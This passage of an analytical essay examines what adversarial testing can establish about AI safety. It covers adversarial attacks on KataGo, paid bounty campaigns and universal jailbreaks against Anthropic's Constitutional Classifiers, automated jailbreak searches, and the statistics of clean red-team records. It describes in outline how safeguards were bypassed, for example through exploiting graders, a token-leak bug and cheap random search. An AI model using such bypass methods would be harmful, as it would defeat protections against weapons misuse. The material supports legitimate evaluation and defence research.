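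The defences did make attacks harder. The cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI. The outside adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding those attacks is the bottleneck. In the arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side.

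In the arms race, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, they could have reported that a determined attack had largely failed. But the ninth adversary beat all of those versions, even with a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the versions were no more robust than the final one and that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

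One remedy they suggest is training against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, League and PSRO, in a two-player task. Both methods produced players that were harder to exploit than those from ordinary single-player training. But an opponent trained against each frozen player eventually won more than half the time, whichever method had produced the player.

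KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, according to the KataGo training site. The vision-transformer result is a reason not to assume that the switch removes the weakness, though that program had far less training than KataGo (563 GPU-days) and was weaker for the same amount of search.

### What a repair establishes

Let aₙ be 1 if the old program loses game n on some numbered list and 0 if it doesn't, and define bₙ the same way for the repaired program. The attack showed that, say, a₄₁₇ = 1. The developers retrain the program, replay the game and find that b₄₁₇ = 0, which gives them one term of the new sequence. The other terms of b are still unknown, even where a was 0, because retraining adjusts the whole network and can spoil a reply that used to be right. Replaying all the old games only gives the developers another clean record, like the one they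 had before the attack.

Some repairs go further and rule out one kind of failure without more testing. The passing rule applies in every position, so KataGo with the rule cannot lose by passing too early. Retraining on examples gives no such guarantee, even for the failure it targets. In the arms race, each version of KataGo still lost a few percent of its games to the adversary it had just trained against.

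Software security has the same problem. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents to attack and repair programs in turn. In 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, the attacker won 115. In one of them a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original attack, after which the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. (The rounds belong to continuing sessions, so 115 out of 117 is not a success rate for independent patches.)

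### A question with finitely many cases

We assume for now that KataGo plays a fixed colour and always makes the same move after the same sequence of moves. A winning strategy against it is then a list of moves, and a witness is one complete game that KataGo loses. The rules forbid repeating a position, so every game ends and there are finitely many games. A computer could in principle play them all, so "no strategy beats this program" is decidable, and we can assert that it is either true or false without LPO.

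KataGo's search is partly random in practice, so the question becomes how often the best possible opponent would win. This number can be computed by working backwards from the finished games:

1. Give each finished game the value 1 if the opponent won and 0 if KataGo did.
2. Where it is KataGo's turn, take the average of the values that can follow, weighted by how likely KataGo is to choose each move.
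3. Where it is the opponent's turn, take the largest value that can follow.

If one of the opponent's moves leads KataGo to blunder with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, and KataGo loses exactly when it blunders, the opponent's turn has the value 0.9. The value at the empty board is KataGo's worst-case rate of losing. If all the probabilities are fractions, so is this rate, and comparing it with a limit takes finitely many steps, so the problems with exact limits on harm rates do not arise. Testing still only estimates the worst case from below.

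It takes no search to prove that a Go program can be beaten if it has to play both colours. White usually receives compensation that includes half a point, so there are no draws, and in a finite game without draws one of the two colours can always force a win. A perfect opponent with that colour would beat any program, but this argument does not establish which colour that is or which moves win.

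So the universal claim, taken literally, was false before anyone tested it. Tseng and colleagues use two weaker standards that a program might meet. The first is that nobody can induce it to make a losing blunder that a human would avoid. The second is that nobody can use little computing power to train an adversary that beats it. Both are still claims about every opponent of a certain kind.

### Is it only a matter of cost?

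The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², legal positions. A billion computers, each examining a billion positions a second, would examine about 3 × 10³⁴ in a billion years. The 106 million training games on KataGo's site contain well under a trillion positions. Even a full list of positions would not be enough for the check described above, because KataGo's reply can depend on how the game reached a position, and there are far more games than positions.

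A language model has far more possible inputs than a Go program. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long. That is at least 10⁴⁸²⁸ prompts for every legal Go position, though any one of them fits into about two kilobytes of memory. A failure can easily lie among prompts that no practical amount of testing will reach, as a later case shows.

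One response is that the only barrier is then the amount of computation required. Unlike in the infinite case, no theorem rules out a short proof about a particular finite system, so there is reason to keep looking for one. The aircraft networks show that the right grouping can reduce an astronomical number of cases to a manageable number. But the computation required may be large even with the best methods. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) proves that Go is complete for exponential space when the board can be any size and a compact formula describes the earlier positions. This means that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The result concerns boards of growing size, so it does not measure the difficulty of the 19 by 19 game, and it does not cover play against one fixed program.

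The other response, from Kang and Kim, is that checking every state of a finite machine would be a proof, not a test, because the list of states is "known to be complete". Checking a list that may be incomplete cannot support a claim about all cases, whether the full list is finite or infinite.

They are right about this, and the point doesn't depend on large numbers. If a machine has ten settings and nine have passed, the tenth may still fail, although with so few settings anyone can test it. The two responses are compatible because the first is about what somebody could find out about KataGo, and the second is about what people were entitled to believe from its record in 2022.

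### Time limits

Engineers often make a question finite by setting a time limit. No general method can determine whether a program will ever delete the files, as the halting argument showed, but we can find out whether it deletes them within T steps by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes the confidentiality and response rules decidable in the same way, provided the response rule covers a fixed number of requests.

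The hope would be to get the answer sooner by reading the code. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can do this for every program and always be right:

1. Suppose that a checker D takes any program and any limit T, always stops, and is always right about whether the program deletes the files within T steps.
2. Write a program d that runs D on d's own text and the limit T, keeping the files out of reach meanwhile.
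3. If D answers that d will not delete the files, d deletes them. If D answers that it will, d does nothing.
4. If d gets D's answer with time to spare, the answer is wrong. Since D is never wrong, its answer must come too late for d to act on it.

Suppose the limit is a million steps and running D inside another program takes ten times as many steps as running it alone. If D answered after 1,000 steps, d would have the answer by about step 10,000 and 990,000 steps left in which to do the opposite. To prevent this, D has to run for about 100,000 steps. So D needs nearly the whole limit, up to a constant factor that depends on how efficiently one program can run another. The factor does not grow with the limit, and d's text grows very little. Raising the limit from a million to a trillion steps adds six digits to that text and multiplies D's work by a million.

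The theorem also covers machines with finite memory and no time limit. A program that uses m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has not deleted the files after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A checker that is always right about such programs must therefore take on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

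This supports the view that finite problems can be hopeless in practice, but, like the halting argument, it doesn't rule out a short proof about one program such as KataGo. A general checker can also be fast if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The checkers in Pérez-Acle's experiment didn't have that option. Each was tested on the program written against it, and every one that answered early was wrong at every limit tried.

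## A public bounty on a guarded language model

Somebody has to judge whether the text produced by an attack on a language model is harmful enough to count, whereas fixed rules determine who wins a game of Go. Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, ran into this problem in two large tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen users' messages and the model's responses and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

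The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. Their main target is universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that these matter most because making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need detailed and correct help with almost all of them.

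### Two campaigns

The figures for both tests come from Sharma and colleagues' paper and from the company's own web page, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days in February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
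| Success | One approach gets detailed answers to all ten | One approach gets detailed answers to all eight |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |

For the private bounty, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 per report. It counted participants as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Based on usage logs, the estimated total time spent red-teaming had a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions in enough detail. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a commercial product.

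When Anthropic published the result, it warned that the filters might not prevent every universal jailbreak, and it opened the public demonstration the same day. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case, partly because the approach needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

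### One approach for every question

We can number the possible approaches 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let uₙ be 1 if approach n gets a satisfactory answer to every question on the list, and 0 if it does not. Finding uₙ for any one approach takes only ten trials, or eight in the demonstration. A successful approach is therefore a witness that other people can check by repeating those trials. "No universal jailbreak exists" means that uₙ = 0 for every n, which is the usual kind of universal safety claim. Having few questions makes each approach easy to check, but it doesn't reduce the number of approaches.

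The word "universal" hides a difficulty about the order of two phrases:

- For every question, there is an approach that works.
- There is an approach that works for every question.

The first statement was already true in the private bounty. According to Sharma and colleagues, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, if success means getting at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. So each of the ten questions was answered in at least one report, and a person who had pooled all the reports would have had all ten answers.

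With a finite list, the first statement almost implies the second, because "use Ann's method on question 1 and Bob's on question 2" is also an approach. The contest rules had to exclude such patchworks. This is reasonable because the list stands in for a whole field, and a patchwork for ten known questions may not help with an eleventh. But deciding what counts as a single approach takes judgement, which checking ten answers would not otherwise require. An approach that works on all ten questions is also a witness only for those ten, and further questions are needed to show how well it works on the rest of the field.

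None of the 113 reports in the first phase met the standard. This made it plausible that people with similar skills, time and pay would find the prototype hard to break, though how much evidence an unsuccessful campaign provides is a separate, statistical question. The second phase refuted the universal claim for the demonstration system. It did not refute the claim about the prototype, because the questions had changed and probably the filters had too. But it gave a reason not to treat thousands of fruitless hours as a sign that there was nothing to find. If the demonstration had closed after five days, Anthropic would have had a second clean record, even though the system had a universal jailbreak.

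### Later filters and later attackers

Anthropic kept improving the filters and paying people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions, each tested on eight questions. The paper calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets adequate answers to more than five of them.

| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
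|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious chats | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

In the third row, bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but this result is misleading too, because experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. No universal jailbreak was found in the production version either, but it received only about a third as many queries. At the third version's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up only one or two high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding just one in the production version is weak evidence that it is more robust. Its clearest advantage over the third version is that it needs only about an eighth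 of the computing. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, slightly more than the third version's 0.036% but far less than the 44% that the prototype in the private bounty refused.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that nobody had "yet" discovered a universal jailbreak for this version. In February, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that the institute's automated search had found a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. The jailbreak worked on harmful questions that the search had not used, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the bounty's standard.

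*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute FAR.AI, is the broadest recent comparison and covers the flagship models of July 2026. The researchers prepared 1,500 approaches and called an approach universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one of five fields. They found hundreds of universal approaches against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, including the British institute's, because such attacks cost too much to run at this scale. The paper states that passing its tests does not guarantee that a model is secure.

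### Marking the answers

These counts record each result as a 0 or a 1, but answers vary in how much dangerous detail they contain. In the private bounty, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question and compiled the key facts from its answers into a rubric. A language model then counted how many of those facts appeared in an attacker's answer. To pass, the answer had to score at least half the unguarded model's average. If that average were 8 points, an answer would need at least 4 to pass.

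The bounty's result depended on where the cut-offs were set. When Sharma and colleagues required half as much detail as the unguarded model gave, nine reports passed on at least seven of the ten questions. When they required about as much detail, no report passed on more than five. Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on "a majority" of the target questions. By that description and the half-detail standard, all nine reports might have counted as universal jailbreaks, in which case the private bounty would not have ended without one.

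Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports had mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters. They believe that many answers with fairly high scores were much less useful than the unguarded model's. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but they traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after a filter had flagged the answer. They excluded it because the filters had done their job. That is fair if the claim is only about the filters, but the report is still an example of failure in the system that people were actually using.

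Graders also make mistakes. In the public demonstration, the automated grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for question 4. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have received a different verdict if it had run the grader again. This covers only the errors that a second run would have corrected. To learn how often a grader is wrong, researchers need an independent standard, and Timm and colleagues used people. They labelled 600 answers by hand and compared the labels with those of their automated grader:

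- The two agreed on 89.0% of the answers.
- The grader passed 2.3% of the answers that people had judged to be failed attacks.
- It missed 23.6% of the answers that people had judged to be successful attacks, and 33% of those in biology.

The misses matter a great deal for a clean record. Suppose an approach worked on every biology question and the grader missed a third of the successes at random. The approach would score about 67% on average, below the 75% it needed to count as universal. The misses are probably less frequent for approaches that work very well, because Timm and colleagues did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. A rule that every answer must pass is more fragile still. With a 23.6% chance of a miss on each answer, a perfect approach would pass all ten questions at the first marking only about 7% of the time. (Anthropic's grader may have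 been better, and users of the demonstration could ask it to mark an answer again.)

A wrong pass has the opposite effect and creates a witness to a failure that never happened. Later tests cannot change a 1 in the sequence of results, but regrading can. Even the human labels are not final, because the people who wrote them were not specialists in the weapons concerned, and two annotators sometimes disagreed. Testing a nerve agent recipe decisively would mean following it, which no responsible tester will do. The witness in Anthropic's demonstration therefore shows that the model produced text above a certain standard of detail, and a chemist would have to judge how dangerous that text was.

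In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, and the company shut it off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed it knew of a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report at Anthropic's request, called the behaviour "the model working as intended", in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The dispute was mainly about whether the model's replies broke a rule and so counted as a failure, which rerunning the same prompts could not have settled.

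The government relaxed its controls about two weeks later, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By then Anthropic had added a filter that, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, blocks the disputed technique "in over 99% of cases". That rate covers only one technique, and some attempts to use it may still get through. There was still no shared standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, though Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were working on one.

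### What attackers can get

Even if the grading is perfect, tests arguably show only the least that attackers can get from a model, not the most. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this argument about AI abilities in general. A model that completes a task has the ability, but when a model fails, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, and they have no principled method for telling whether they got the best out of it. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

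Jailbreak results depend on the tester in the same way. Timm and colleagues built all their attacks from the same set of components. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

Barnett and Thiergart themselves supply the best reply. When the danger is misuse by people, it does not matter what an ideal attacker could get out of the model, only what the actual attackers can. This allows a more limited argument:

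1. The red team would have found any universal jailbreak that the expected attackers could find.
2. The red team found none.
3. So the expected attackers will find none.

The argument is valid, and it reaches a conclusion about attacks that nobody has tried because its first premise already covers all of them. That premise is mainly about people, so the evidence for it has to come from comparing the red team with the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. Anthropic's participants had some advantages too. They knew how the filters were arranged and learned which of their answers had passed, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout the week-long demonstration, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious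 users and repaired weaknesses.

In other respects the participants may have been weaker than some attackers. They could collect their money as soon as they got half as much detail as the unguarded model gave, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Experts outside the bounty broke the third version of the filters, which shows that the bounty's participants were no substitute for the strongest attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats, and they doubt that evaluators can match a state with large resources and secret expertise.

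The British result is compatible with a claim limited to amateurs. UK AISI says its attack took months of research, while Anthropic's filters are designed to resist less skilled people with less time. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. But an amateur doesn't have to discover a jailbreak that an expert shares, and the search itself cost only about $330 to run. The institute therefore withheld some details of the method and all the successful prompts. So a claim about "the expected attackers" has to account for whatever they can copy or buy, and it may become false even if the model doesn't change.

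Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 eventually, and aims to make them very expensive to produce and to detect their use quickly. Testing how much a jailbreak costs is more realistic than testing whether one exists, but it still can't show that every attack would be expensive. Timm and colleagues estimate that their random search finds a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, which shows that breaking the model can be cheap. For the two models they could not break, they calculate a minimum cost for an attacker who searches in the same way, but an attacker with a better method might pay less.

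## No harmful answers in 520 prompts

Two months of paid attacks on Anthropic's filters turned up no universal jailbreak. That was some evidence that the filters worked, but it is hard to say how much, because the attackers chose each prompt in light of the last. The strength of the evidence is easier to calculate for a fixed list of prompts, such as AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model answers each request once and none of the answers is harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that this result supports an upper bound on the model's harm rate, but not the claim that the model cannot give a harmful answer, which is false for most language models anyway.

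### Every answer has some probability

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂, z₃, … into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + …)

The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets a positive probability. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 5, 2 and −3, their probabilities would be 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. The computer picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too.

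A model that samples in this way therefore has some chance of writing any text up to its maximum length, including a correct recipe for a nerve agent. Choosing tokens by rolling dice would also give some chance of writing the recipe. If the recipe has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in a thousand, the whole recipe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, so nobody will ever see it. It is more useful to ask how large the harm rate is, meaning the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) say in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that safety training can make this rate extremely small, but that it is "rarely exactly zero".

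There are exceptions:

- With greedy decoding, the computer always takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt then always gets the same answer, apart from rounding differences, so its harm rate is either 0 or 100%.
- With truncated sampling, the computer drops the unlikely tokens before it picks one. If it keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 95%, the other two tokens in the example have a probability of exactly 0.
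- A filter can block an answer that the model has written, and rounding can turn a tiny probability into 0.

In such cases, the system may be unable to give a particular answer to a particular prompt. With greedy decoding, a single run shows whether it can, but the claim about all prompts still needs a certificate.

Many developers also adjust the temperature, a number by which the computer divides the scores before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the third token's probability falls from 0.03% to about one in nine million, but not to 0. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt, they saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A harm rate therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and a model that gives no harmful answers at one temperature may give some at another.

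### What one harmful answer establishes

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

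Each of those harmful answers proves that the model can fail but gives little information about how often it does. If exactly one of 10,000 answers is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, a more than 200-fold range. A red team that publishes a harmful answer without saying how many attempts it made gives no information about frequency.

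The witness is also harder to check than before, because entering the same prompt again will probably produce a harmless answer. But anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate how likely the harmful answer was. Nazeri and colleagues use such calculations to find lower bounds on the harm rate for a single prompt. If they find two different harmful answers, one with a probability of three in a million and the other one in a million, the harm rate for that prompt is at least four in a million. They steer the search towards harmful text, but the bound holds even if the steering works badly, because it depends only on the answers they find. An upper bound would require showing that nearly all the remaining probability belongs to harmless answers, and it is spread over far too many possible answers to list.

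Sampling each prompt once can also mislead in ordinary testing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers and found that single answers would mislabel about 7.5% of prompts. The majority verdict itself misses rare harms, since a prompt that produces one dangerous answer in 20 still counts as safe.

### The bound from a clean record

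Suppose a tester draws each prompt at random from a stated distribution and runs the model on it once. Each trial fails with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts this gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. The rule of three approximates p as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here that is 3/520, or 0.58%.

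The "95%" means that if the model's harm rate were above 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. It does not mean that this model has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That chance would also depend on what we knew about the model beforehand. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so their formula gives a bound of 0.71% for the same result.

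Imperfect grading raises the bound further. The automated grader that FAR.AI checked against human labels missed 23.6% of successful attacks. If a grader missed that share of harmful answers at random, finding none in 520 prompts would put the upper bound on the true harm rate at 0.75%.

The bound shrinks as more prompts produce no harmful answers, but it never reaches 0. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand warned medical researchers in 1983 not to conclude that there is no risk just because they have seen no events, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

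A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a failure rate well below the bound of 0.57%. Its chance of getting through all 520 prompts without a failure is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification, which is a fair name if a rate of one in 1,000 is unacceptable. The chance is 94.9% for a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts and 0.5% for one that fails once in 100.

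### How many prompts are enough

Kaur calculates how many prompts a tester needs, all without a failure, for several purposes:

| Purpose | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a model with this rate less than a 5% chance of a clean record | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
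| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last three rows compare a model with the stated rate to one with half that rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio for a clean record on 520 prompts is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. For somebody who started with even odds, the chance of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

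The size of the shift needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs the shift in the last row.

Kaur compares these numbers with eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a rate of one in 100, but none is large enough at one in 1,000. Kaur then supposes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Even a test of that size could not shift the odds by a factor of 2 for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur says developers will need some other kind of evidence for any danger this rare, but does not claim that any particular danger is.

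Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. If a company reports that it halved its harm rate on a test set of this size, the drop may be due to chance.

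### When a clean record outweighs a failure

Kaur compares the evidence from a clean record with the evidence from a single failure. The next table shows how far each shifts the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate, when the test has 520 prompts:

| Higher rate | Clean record | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
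| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

A single failure in 520 prompts can count in a model's favour. A model that fails on one prompt in 100 would fail about five times in 520, and a model with half that rate would fail about two or three times, so one failure fits the lower rate better.

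When one failure rate is twice another, a clean record on 520 prompts and a record with a single failure are equally strong evidence if the higher rate, p, is about 1.33 in 1,000. The clean record favours the lower rate by a factor c, whose natural logarithm is about 520 × p/2. A failure on any given prompt is twice as likely at the higher rate, but the 519 passes favour the lower rate by a factor of almost c, so the record with one failure favours the higher rate by about 2/c. The two factors are equal when c² = 2, which gives p = 0.693/520, or 0.00133. The clean record is the stronger evidence only when p is above this value. The value falls in proportion as the number of prompts rises, so for a test of 5,200 prompts it would be about 0.13 in 1,000.

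This comparison concerns only the harm rate, since one confirmed failure still refutes the universal safety claim.

### Why attack success is poor evidence

Many red teams report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Suppose a red team's method succeeds against 90% of the models that pose a high risk, and then fails against a new model. That sounds reassuring, but its value depends on how often the method succeeds against models whose risk is acceptable:

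- If it succeeds against 10% of them, its failure is nine times as likely for an acceptable model (90%) as for a risky one (10%).
- If it succeeds against 85% of them, its failure is only one and a half times as likely for an acceptable model (15%) as for a risky one (10%).
- If it succeeds against 90% of them, its failure gives no information about which kind of model this is.

These are Kaur's invented figures. A developer can estimate the success rate against risky models by running the same method on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur reports that almost no developer publishes this rate. The rate against acceptable models is harder to measure because someone first has to know that a model is acceptable.

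By this calculation, testing with skilled attackers gives stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. In the first case, one failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of 9. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same when the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because prompts based on earlier replies are not independent. For the same reason, the rule of three does not apply to the 300,000 chats in Anthropic's public demonstration, which came from 339 people.

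### Prompts that resemble one another

Even the prompts on a fixed list are rarely independent. People often write them by filling in templates or rewording a few originals, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

In the extreme case, the 520 prompts consist of 52 families of ten, and a model always treats all members of a family alike. The test then has only 52 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to 5.6%. Usually the members of a family are less alike. Statisticians describe their resemblance with a correlation ρ, and estimate the number of independent trials by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent trials. With families of 25 and the same correlation, they are equivalent to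 about 153. Kaur warns that using these smaller numbers in the formula for the bound gives only a rough answer, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same difficulty. Kaur examines a result Anthropic published for Claude 2. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and for four of the prompts the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. This gives an estimate of the rate for prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not of the rate for answers, which is what users would experience, because the company did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled answers showed the problem.

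These bounds also apply only to the distribution the prompts came from. AdvBench's prompts are not a random sample of any population, and harmful requests from real attackers may look quite different.

### Stopping as soon as the results are clear

A tester does not have to choose the number of trials in advance. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test in the 1940s that lets the tester stop once the evidence is strong enough. It requires two rates. Suppose that a harm rate of 0.5% is acceptable and one of 1% is not, and that the tester will accept a 5% chance of error in each direction. The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far at a rate of 1% divided by their probability at 0.5%. It starts at 1 and changes after every trial:

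1. After a pass, multiply the ratio by 0.99/0.995, which is about 0.995.
2. After a failure, multiply it by 0.01/0.005, which is 2.
3. If the ratio is 19 or more, stop and accept the higher rate. If it is 1/19 or less, stop and accept the lower rate. Otherwise, run another trial.

The number 19 is 0.95/0.05, from the two error rates. (They are approximate, because the ratio can jump past a limit instead of landing on it.)

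If there are no failures, the ratio after n trials is (0.99/0.995)ⁿ, which first drops below 1/19 at trial 585, and the tester accepts the lower rate. Offsetting one failure takes about 138 passes, so a tester who sees one failure needs 724 trials to accept it. The earliest possible rejection is at trial 5, if all five trials fail. Five failures are still enough to reject if they all come within the first 108 trials.

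The sequential tester needs 585 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1%, while Kaur's table gives only 299. The tester in Kaur's calculation runs 299 trials and gives up at the first failure. The sequential tester can carry on after a failure and still accept the model, so the 5% allowance for error also has to cover records with one failure, two failures and so on. A model with a failure rate of 1% would get through 585 trials without a failure only 0.28% of the time, which leaves most of the 5% for records with failures.

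On average, the test takes about 1,700 trials if the true rate is 0.5% and about 1,400 if it is 1%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need roughly 3,100 for the same error rates. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a similar difference for AI agents, where a sequential test takes roughly 58 sessions to distinguish 85% reliability from 95%, while a standard fixed-size formula requires 184.

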